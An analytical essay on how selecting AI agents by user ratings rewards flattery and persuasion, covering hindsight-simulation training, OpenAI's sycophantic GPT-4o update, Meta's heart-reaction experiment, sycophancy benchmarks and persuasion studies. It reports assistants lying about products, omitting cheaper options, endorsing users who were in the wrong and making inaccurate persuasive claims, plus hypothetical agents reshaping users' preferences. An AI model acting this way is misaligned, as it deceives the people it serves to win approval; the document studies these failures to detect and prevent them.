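One reason not to rely too heavily on these figures is that they come from a single calculus course. In the 2008 version of the study, which covered all subjects, Carrell and West describe ratings as poor predictors of later results, not negative ones. It is also uncertain whether the professors who do best in the introductory course do worse later. The two rankings of professors have a correlation of −0.68, but the covariance in the statistical model implies a correlation of only about −0.15, and the true value could easily be zero.

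The cause is unclear too. Less experienced professors' students did better at first and worse later. Carrell and West suggest that these professors may teach more narrowly to the exam, which all professors see in advance. But students with a disappointing first grade may have worked harder afterwards. In that case their professors did not teach them better, and the students were right to rate them poorly.

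### Patient satisfaction and health

The evidence from medicine is more dramatic but weaker. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used national surveys of 51,946 American adults, who rated their care overall and reported how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them. In the following year, the most satisfied quarter of patients had 8.8% higher health care costs and 12% higher odds of a hospital admission than the least satisfied quarter.

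The researchers also followed 36,428 of these people for an average of 3.9 years. After adjusting for age, income, illness, earlier use of health care and other factors, they found that the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of dying (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do little good and sometimes cause harm.

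Unlike the Air Force Academy's students, these patients were not randomly assigned, so satisfied patients may differ from dissatisfied ones in other ways. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012), a letter to the journal, gave methodological reasons why the result might be spurious. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the data and separated deaths that good medical care can prevent from those it cannot. Satisfaction was significantly associated only with the deaths that care could not have prevented, which is hard to explain if the doctors' behaviour was to blame. More than half of the patients had also moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year, so one year's rating is a poor guide to the care they received over the next four years.

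Other research casts doubt on the idea that unnecessary treatment makes patients happier. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* found that doctors whose patients received more low-value care did not get meaningfully better ratings.

Some of the original researchers repeated the analysis with 92,952 people in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). They found no association between satisfaction and mortality after adjusting for age, income and similar characteristics. When they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying within the two-year survey period. In a further analysis, they found this link only in women. They take the effect of adjusting for health as evidence against the objection that satisfied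 patients are simply sicker, since the adjustment should then have weakened the link.

But the adjustment could have created the link. Some people are generous with every score they give, including their rating of their own health. If a generous and a critical person both describe their health as good, the generous one is probably sicker. Adjusting for reported health would then link satisfaction to a higher risk of death, even if the doctors did nothing wrong.

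The medical studies therefore do not establish that pleasing patients harms them. But none of the mortality analyses found that satisfied patients lived significantly longer, so satisfaction would be a poor way to choose doctors who keep people alive. The patients were looking back on up to a year of care, but asking later did not solve the problem because most people cannot tell even afterwards whether they needed a treatment.

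### Rating after seeing the outcome

When an agent recommends products, the outcome is easier to see, but collecting real outcomes takes time, and letting people make bad purchases just to train a model is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcomes instead, using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). Their paper appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

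They measure the benefit of a conversation by what happens after it. If the conversation ends at time k and the user then acts over N further steps, the user's utility is

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N.

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is what the user does, and θ stands for the user's preferences. The function r measures how good the result is by those preferences, and γ is a discount factor. What the agent says counts only through its effect on what the user does.

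At the end of the conversation the user does not know this utility and has to guess it. Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of estimating it:

- The foresight value is the expected utility if the world is as the user now believes it to be. An immediate rating reflects this value, and the agent can raise it by changing the user's beliefs.
- The hindsight value is the expected utility according to a world model, a separate model that predicts what will happen when the user acts. The world model does not see the conversation, so the agent's claims cannot mislead it.

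Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. No television on offer has 8K resolution, but the agent says one does, and the shopper is 90% sure this is true. Buying it has a foresight value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 but a hindsight value of −1. If the agent tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing, and both values are 0. The lie therefore earns a higher rating than the truth if the shopper rates the agent immediately, but a lower one if the shopper rates it in hindsight.

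To train an assistant in this way, Liang and colleagues simulated shoppers with a larger language model, which also served as the world model. Each comparison had four steps:

1. A shopper with one essential requirement talks to the assistants of two shops. Each assistant can see the price and eight features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them.
2. The shopper decides which product to buy, if any.
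3. The world model reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement. Ordinary training skips this step.
4. The shopper says which shop gave the better service.

The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train small language models, either through a reward model, as in standard RLHF, or directly on the comparisons. They then scored the resulting purchases. The score for a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

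When one of these models learned from immediate ratings through a reward model, simulated shoppers gave it an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average utility was −0.71. Hindsight training lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the utility to 0.18. A developer who looked only at ratings would have rejected the better assistant. Training directly on immediate comparisons did less harm than using a reward model, but the utility was still −0.51.

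The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. Replacing it with the small assistant's own model still gave a utility of 0.12. The world model's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the shopper, so the assistant can't gain by making a product sound better than it is. It could still learn to steer shoppers towards products that the world model overrates, so a developer should check some of the simulated outcomes against real ones.

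### A test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two of their trained assistants on 200 people in the United States. Each participant received a shopping task with a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about that feature or the price, read the assistant's pre-generated answers, and then buy a product or leave. They rated the service immediately. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

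| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, which is well within the range of chance with about 100 people per assistant. Once people knew how their purchases had turned out, the ratings differed by more than a full point. If a company tested the assistants on millions of users, it could establish that a difference as small as 0.05 was real, and it would then launch the assistant that harmed its customers. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the researchers found no significant correlation between a person's initial rating and how well the purchase turned out.

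The experiment shows that the timing of a question can matter a great deal, but the conditions were favourable. Participants were not spending their own money, and the researchers gave them a single clear requirement. The study took about five minutes and used only ten shopping tasks, all from the same simulated marketplace as the training data. Someone who has owned a real television for a year may care about many things that were not on the list.

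### Where hindsight falls short

A hindsight rating reflects only what the person learns about the outcome. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and said that no other model was suitable. The shopper bought it and found that the racks were adjustable. The simulation gave shoppers no information about products they had not bought, so the shopper never learned about the $770 model and training did not penalise the assistant for leaving it out.

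To close this gap, the study also tested a version that gave the evaluator full information. In a real shop, a developer could do something similar by showing customers a sample of the alternatives before asking for the later rating. This is easy for dishwashers but impossible for careers, because nobody can show people how their lives would have gone in a different one.

The outcome may also take longer to appear than the simulation covers. A buyer can check a television's resolution on the first evening, but it may take decades to find out whether a pension plan was a good choice. Liang and colleagues prove that looking only N steps ahead can misstate the difference in utility between two assistants by at most γᴺ⁺¹R/(1 − γ), where R is the gap between the best and worst result in a single step. Since R/(1 − γ) is the largest difference possible, γᴺ⁺¹ is the share of it that can remain hidden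 in the worst case. If a step is a month and γ is 0.95, that share is 81% when looking three months ahead, 51% when looking a year ahead and 4% when looking five years ahead.

Simulation is also easier for shopping advice, where a table lists every product's features, than for most other advice. To simulate what happens after someone confronts their brother about an inheritance, the world model has to predict how the brother will react and what follows from that. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such chains of events need more adaptable simulation. If the world model consistently mispredicts them, training will favour advice that works only in the simulation.

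Waiting to ask for feedback may not help with credence goods, such as an operation the patient may not have needed. A developer can still use hindsight if someone else supplies the missing facts. For example, the developer could have independent specialists review a sample of cases and show patients the findings before asking for a rating. The quality of the feedback then depends mostly on the specialists.

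### When the agent has changed what people want

Even someone who knows the full outcome may judge it by standards that the agent has changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but truly satisfied, so she would rate the assistant highly in hindsight, although the outcome might have horrified her at the start.

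In this situation, looking further ahead can make matters worse. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it also turns him into a believer, who values each further exposure at 100. Over two steps the system breaks even, and over ten it gains 800. If it adds up Bob's reactions over any period longer than two steps, its best strategy is to convert him.

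One could judge everything by the preferences Bob had at the start. The system would then not try to change them. But if he was already a believer when it learned them, it would show him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient wants at the beginning of treatment. If the patient initially approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

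One comparison of eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count found that every rule either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that in many situations the system may do nothing. The most cautious rule allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to hold. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that such caution makes alignment trivial, and that influencing people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. That seems right, since a good piano teacher also changes what a child enjoys.

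We can't distinguish the piano teacher from the system that converts Bob by the scores alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a different story, in which the influence seems desirable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count.

A designer can at least find out whether an agent is changing what people want by asking users about their goals before they start and again some months later, then comparing any changes with those in a randomly chosen group that did not use the agent. If the agent's users have moved further from their original goals than the others, a good hindsight rating is not enough. The designer can then show these users their original goals and ask whether they are glad they changed their minds. Their answers are not conclusive, because the agent has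 already influenced them, so someone should also check whether it changed their minds with true information and sound reasons.

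## Testing whether ratings reward flattery

Few companies will give up immediate ratings, because they are plentiful, cost little to collect and are available before the next release. A company can test how strongly its ratings reward flattery before it relies on them. OpenAI did not find out how strongly its own ratings did so until April 2025, after it had released a flattering version of GPT-4o to all ChatGPT users.

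### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but invented numbers can show how this happens. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 1 point higher on predicted thumbs ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs ratings 0.1, the flattering answer is 0.17 points behind overall. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.09 points ahead, so training favours it even though neither answer's score on the primary signal has changed.

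The model then went through OpenAI's usual checks and generally scored well on test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. The A/B test was favourable too. Some expert testers were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI decided that this was not enough reason to hold it back when its test results were good.

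The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful for A/B testing. The standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

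OpenAI's own account mentions only "usage patterns", not daily returns. The detail about daily returns matters because flattery could raise both signals, so the second added little protection, even though two signals that agree normally inspire more confidence than one. The A/B test could not show how much of the increase came from flattery because the candidates also differed in other abilities.

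OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had identified the problem but had no measurement of it to weigh against the A/B test results.

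OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and that night the company changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version in full, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

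OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. The sycophancy tests are probably the most valuable change, because testers who have doubts about a model can support them with a score. Volunteers may be less helpful if most of them already like the product.

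### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta, unlike OpenAI, has published how the outcome changes with the weight given to user feedback. Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight that training gave to predicted heart reactions. Reward models trained on annotators' judgements scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

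| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a 28% increase means only about 28 more of them per 100,000 messages. It came with a 16% fall in the average helpfulness score on a fixed set of prompts. That score is only a prediction of what annotators prefer, so the fall doesn't prove that users were worse off. The gain for the middle version is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 19%.

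In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The most heavily trained version said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. OpenAI's HH, by contrast, prolonged conversations too much, so a designer cannot assume that all approval signals change an agent's behavior in the same way.

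The goodbyes were conspicuous but probably explain little of the gain. If a message with "bye" continued to earn twice the usual number of hearts, the extra goodbyes would have raised the total by about 2%. Most of the other 26 points presumably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues found when they read the answers, and from other changes that are harder to spot, so removing the goodbyes would have left almost all of the gain. The largest increases were in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

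Given one message that had received a heart and one that had not, the model that predicted hearts ranked them correctly 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users do give hearts to answers they believe are correct. A reward model's accuracy at predicting feedback is therefore weak evidence that it rewards the truth.

Meta limited the damage by trying several weights and watching what happened. Han and colleagues suggest that a later version could reward predicted hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. They did not measure whether the chatbot became more likely to agree with users, a tendency that can do more harm than a cheerful tone.

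### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the descriptions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where readers had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

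The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half, chosen at random, got a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as ordinary commercial models do, and the rest got one that disapproved.

On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were about 1 point more convinced that they had been in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A developer choosing between the two chatbots by quality ratings or intended reuse would have picked the agreeable one.

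Some participants were surely in the right in these conflicts, but nobody knows which ones. Random assignment gave both chatbots roughly the same mix of conflicts, so the difference in people's confidence came from the chatbot rather than the facts. A later rating would correct this only if people had found out how the other person saw the conflict.

The other two experiments used invented scenarios based on Reddit cases in which readers had blamed the writer. In one, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the answer, making it either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how right people felt or how they rated the answer's quality. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

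Participants had a single conversation and only said whether they would return, and the study had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The researchers had tried neutral answers, but people tended to read them as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap arose because people like agreement and how much because they dislike disapproval. This hardly matters for selection by ratings, since either would favour the agent that takes the user's side. The finding also fits the thumbs-ups that Claude's users gave to conversations that could distort their judgement.

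### What current tests measure

In 2022, researchers led by Ethan Perez measured sycophancy by asking models questions after a user had described their views. Newer tests measure other behaviour. According to the overview in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), SYCON Bench measures how quickly and how often a model gives up its position under sustained pressure, and ELEPHANT, by Cheng and others, measures excessive validation of a person's self-image.

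These behaviours do not always occur together. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran several tests on four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their instructions. One version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, one had to be mildly agreeable, and one had to be strongly agreeable.

| Test | Accuracy first | No instructions | Mildly agreeable | Strongly agreeable |
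|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, no user opinion given | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Correct after repeated challenges from a mistaken user | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Takes the side of both parties to the same conflict | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Praises work more if the user says they really like it | 65% | 95% | 92% | 90% |

The first row helps explain how a sycophantic model can pass a company's ordinary tests. All four versions are equally knowledgeable, and the difference appears only when a user expresses an opinion. In the last row, the model without special instructions did worst, so a developer who ran only that test would have concluded that instructions to be agreeable do no harm.

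Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, people rated their satisfaction with the version without instructions 4.41 and with the accuracy-first version 3.76, and they found the accuracy-first version less respectful and trusted it less. The two agreeable versions scored about the same as the version without instructions.

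The last result is partly reassuring, because it suggests that more flattery does not raise ratings once an assistant is fairly agreeable. But it did not lower them either. Participants rated the strongly agreeable version, which gave in to almost every mistaken user, about as highly as the ordinary one. The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could also have missed a small preference for flattery.

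People may have rated the accuracy-first version lower because it disagreed or because it was less warm, and the instructions did not separate the two. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with tone suggests that agreement matters more. Another weakness is that the accuracy figures come from factual questions, while the ratings come from policy discussions, which often had no correct answer. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to improve emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good, so flattery did no measurable harm, although the task may have been too easy to show any.

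Scores also depend on details of the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the SycEval benchmark, points out that SycEval changes the timing and strength of a user's objection together, so researchers can't tell which made the model give in. It also cites findings that scores are quite different when the same claim is phrased as a question instead of a statement, and that researchers often rely on automated judges without checking them against what people perceive as flattery.

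Companies can also look for flattery in real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated judge found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall average alone would have hidden the topics that most needed attention. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against the model's answer and 9% when they did not.

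Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships that imitated the ways people push back, and trained its next models on them. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, as if the new models had written the earlier answers themselves. In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship advice. The two models also differed in other ways, so the new training data may not account for all of the improvement.

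### A test with paired answers

Most of these tests measure how much an agent flatters people. Someone who selects agents by ratings also needs to know whether the ratings reward flattery. Testing this requires pairs of answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user. The following procedure works for any agent whose answers someone can check.

1. Collect a few hundred questions from the agent's own field to which experts know the answer. Ask participants what they believe before they see any answer, and choose questions so that about half of the beliefs are true and half false. If all of them were false, an agent that contradicted everybody would get a perfect score.
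2. Write two answers to each question, one that agrees with the participant and one that disagrees. Keep the length, detail, confidence and politeness the same. To check this, show the answers without the participant's belief to other people, ask how friendly each one is, and rewrite any pair that differs.
3. Write a warm and a plain version of each pair, so that the test can separate a liking for warmth from a liking for agreement.
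4. Have experts mark each answer as correct or incorrect without knowing what the participant believed or how anyone rated it.
5. Show each participant one of the answers at random and ask for a rating in the same way as the product does. Afterwards, tell everyone the correct answer. If the company has a reward model, have it score all the answers too.

The test is harder to run with people's own beliefs, but invented beliefs may give misleading results. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement raised people's confidence about twice as much in one of the invented scenarios as in conversations about their own conflicts.

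To analyse the ratings, suppose that a correct answer earns c points more than an incorrect one, and that an agreeing answer earns s points more than a disagreeing one. If the participant's belief is true, the agreeing answer is also the correct one and leads by s + c. If the belief is false, the agreeing answer is incorrect and leads by s − c. Half the sum of the two leads is s, and half their difference is c. With invented ratings on a five-point scale, the result might look like this:

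| Participant's belief | Agreeing answer | Disagreeing answer | Lead of the agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4.4 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| False | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.3 |

Here s is 0.6 and c is 0.3, so participants reward agreement twice as much as correctness. If users are mistaken in 20% of their questions, an agent that always agrees gets an average rating of 4.34, and one that is always correct gets 4.28. A company that selects by ratings would choose the agreeable agent for its 0.06-point lead, even though it is wrong 20% of the time.

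The paired test also needs far fewer ratings than an A/B test. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, about 175 ratings of each kind of answer give an 80% chance of detecting the 0.3-point lead among mistaken participants. An A/B test would need more than 4,000 ratings of each agent to have the same chance of detecting the 0.06-point difference between them, and its result would make the agreeable agent look better.

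If s is greater than c, the ratings reward flattery whenever a user is mistaken, and the developer should not select by them alone. If c is near zero, as it may have been for Meta's model of heart reactions, even a slight preference for agreement makes the ratings reward flattery. If warmth raises ratings as much as agreement does, the developer can raise them by making the agent warmer while still letting it disagree with users.

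### From a biased rating to a flattering model

The effect of a given bias depends on how hard the developer trains on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that light training on a reward model makes a model agree with false beliefs more often if the model's own answers that agree with mistaken users score higher on average than those that correct them. This is the same comparison as s − c in the paired test, made with the reward model's scores.

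β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model, so harder training means a lower β. If every answer that agrees with a false belief scores d points more than every answer that corrects it, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(d/β). For example, if the starting model agrees with 30% of false beliefs and d is 1, training raises this share to 54% when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 0.5.

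With hard training, however, averages can mislead. Suppose correcting answers always score 1, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times out of ten and 5 otherwise. Agreeing answers then average only 0.5, and light training makes them rarer. But harder training, with β at 1, strongly favors the few that score 5, and the share of answers that agree rises from 30% to 71%. A developer should therefore also check how many of the highest-scoring answers in the test tell a mistaken user that they are right.

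Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often score agreeing responses higher, and that this bias changed behaviour in every setting they tried. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep training from increasing it. Training has little to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief.

Flattery also comes from training that doesn't use ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of their training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. After the models had learned from examples of good answers, but before any training on preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. For one model, the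 biggest later increase on a test of agreement with users' opinions came after a further stage that rewarded verifiably correct solutions.

User ratings may still encourage flattery, since the study did not cover models trained on thumbs-ups or hearts from a product's own users. But its results mean that a developer can remove the bias from its ratings and still have a flattering agent. The developer should therefore also test the agent, before and after training on feedback, by asking it the same question when the user states no opinion, a true belief and a false belief. In some tests, the user should object with a good argument, to check that the agent can still change its mind.

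### Complaints and protests

Users complained about the April update at once, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. This suggests that flattery may partly correct itself, because people notice it and find it annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users, unlike the people in the A/B test, hated the model. After the release, they could compare its responses in public. One user shared the chatbot's view that a café for soggy cereal "has potential". People who are told their idea is brilliant can more easily judge whether the praise is deserved once they see that everyone is getting it.

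However, this worked only because the flattery was absurd. The March version returned and remained the default for hundreds of millions of people, although Altman had called it sycophantic too. Complaints can remove the most obvious flattery and leave flattery that is subtle enough to be believed. Some participants in Cheng and colleagues' study described the chatbot that took their side as objective, fair or honest.

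*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied how people notice flattery, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users recognised stock phrases of praise. Others proposed business ideas they knew were bad, compared ChatGPT's answers with other chatbots' answers, or asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed. Most of these methods require people to know the answer already or to be suspicious enough to check. One user remembered the April version of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account.

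The forum's members are not typical users, and Noshin and colleagues selected posts by searching for words related to flattery. Even in those posts, opinions were divided. Some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma or mental illness wanted affirmation and said it helped them. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy altogether may be a mistake. The support may well have real value for some of these users, but we cannot tell from their posts how they fared later, and other users on the forum worried about becoming dependent on it.

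In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and customers can now choose among several personalities.

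Public complaints pushed OpenAI away from flattery in April and back towards a more affirming chatbot by October, which suggests they are not a reliable correction. But the later protesters may not have been asking for flattery. They may have missed GPT-4o's warmth, its agreement or simply a product they were used to, and people seldom say which when they complain. A developer can find out by turning the complaints into test questions. If people who preferred the old model are just as happy with warm answers that point out their mistakes, the company can restore the warmth without the flattery.

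## What persuasion experiments show about influence and accuracy

Besides flattering people, an agent can win good feedback by changing their beliefs, such as by convincing them that a product suits them or that a wrong answer is right. How much an agent selected by feedback could gain from this depends on how much a conversation with an AI changes people's beliefs. Whether it harms them depends largely on whether they end up better informed. Most of the large experiments concern political opinions, but agents that sell or advise deal mainly with personal decisions.

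### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK and 19 language models. The models ranged from small open ones that can run on a laptop to the most advanced of the time, such as GPT-4.5. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, a model argued for one side of one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

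On average, the conversations moved people by 9.4 points. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so results from written adverts or leaflets may understate how persuasive an agent can be. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least, and selection can favour persuasive agents only when agents differ in this way.

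Skilled people are less persuasive than the best models. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more.

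The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours to study their old conversations alongside what the AI would have written at each point. This did not significantly improve their results. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The same study also measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 7 pence and talking to Claude raised it by 21 pence.

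### What happens when developers select for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also tested what happens when a developer selects for this kind of influence. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made two open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o that was far more expensive to build.

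The gain for commercial models was only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter. But the selection was mild, since the reward model only chose among replies the AI would have written anyway. Training the AI to write replies that score well could have a larger effect.

The researchers also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample, the model's ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

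| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the replies that the reward model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Train the model to copy 9,270 highly persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Use GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Tell a model to make up facts | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

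The second row shows that persuasion training need not make a model less accurate, although it didn't make this model more persuasive either. The third row compares two versions of the same product. The later one dates from 27 March, so it is probably the version OpenAI restored after withdrawing its flattering update in April. The gain in persuasion between the two versions was about twice what Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from using ten times as much computing power. But OpenAI had changed many things between them, and nobody outside the company can tell whether user feedback contributed to the gain.

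### Informing and misleading at once

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving the model information about the person added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, although many people worry that an AI will persuade them by working out their personal weaknesses. Of the eight strategies compared, telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

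The number of factual claims seems to matter most. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. In the contest with the debaters, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters who had received extra coaching.

About 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were mostly accurate, but accuracy fell when models made more claims. The March version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use facts and in 78% otherwise. An agent that influences users may therefore not be informing them accurately, which is a problem for anyone who wants to select agents by their effect on users.

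The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate. By these figures, someone who talks to the most persuasive AI hears about three times as many accurate claims as someone in the average condition, and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

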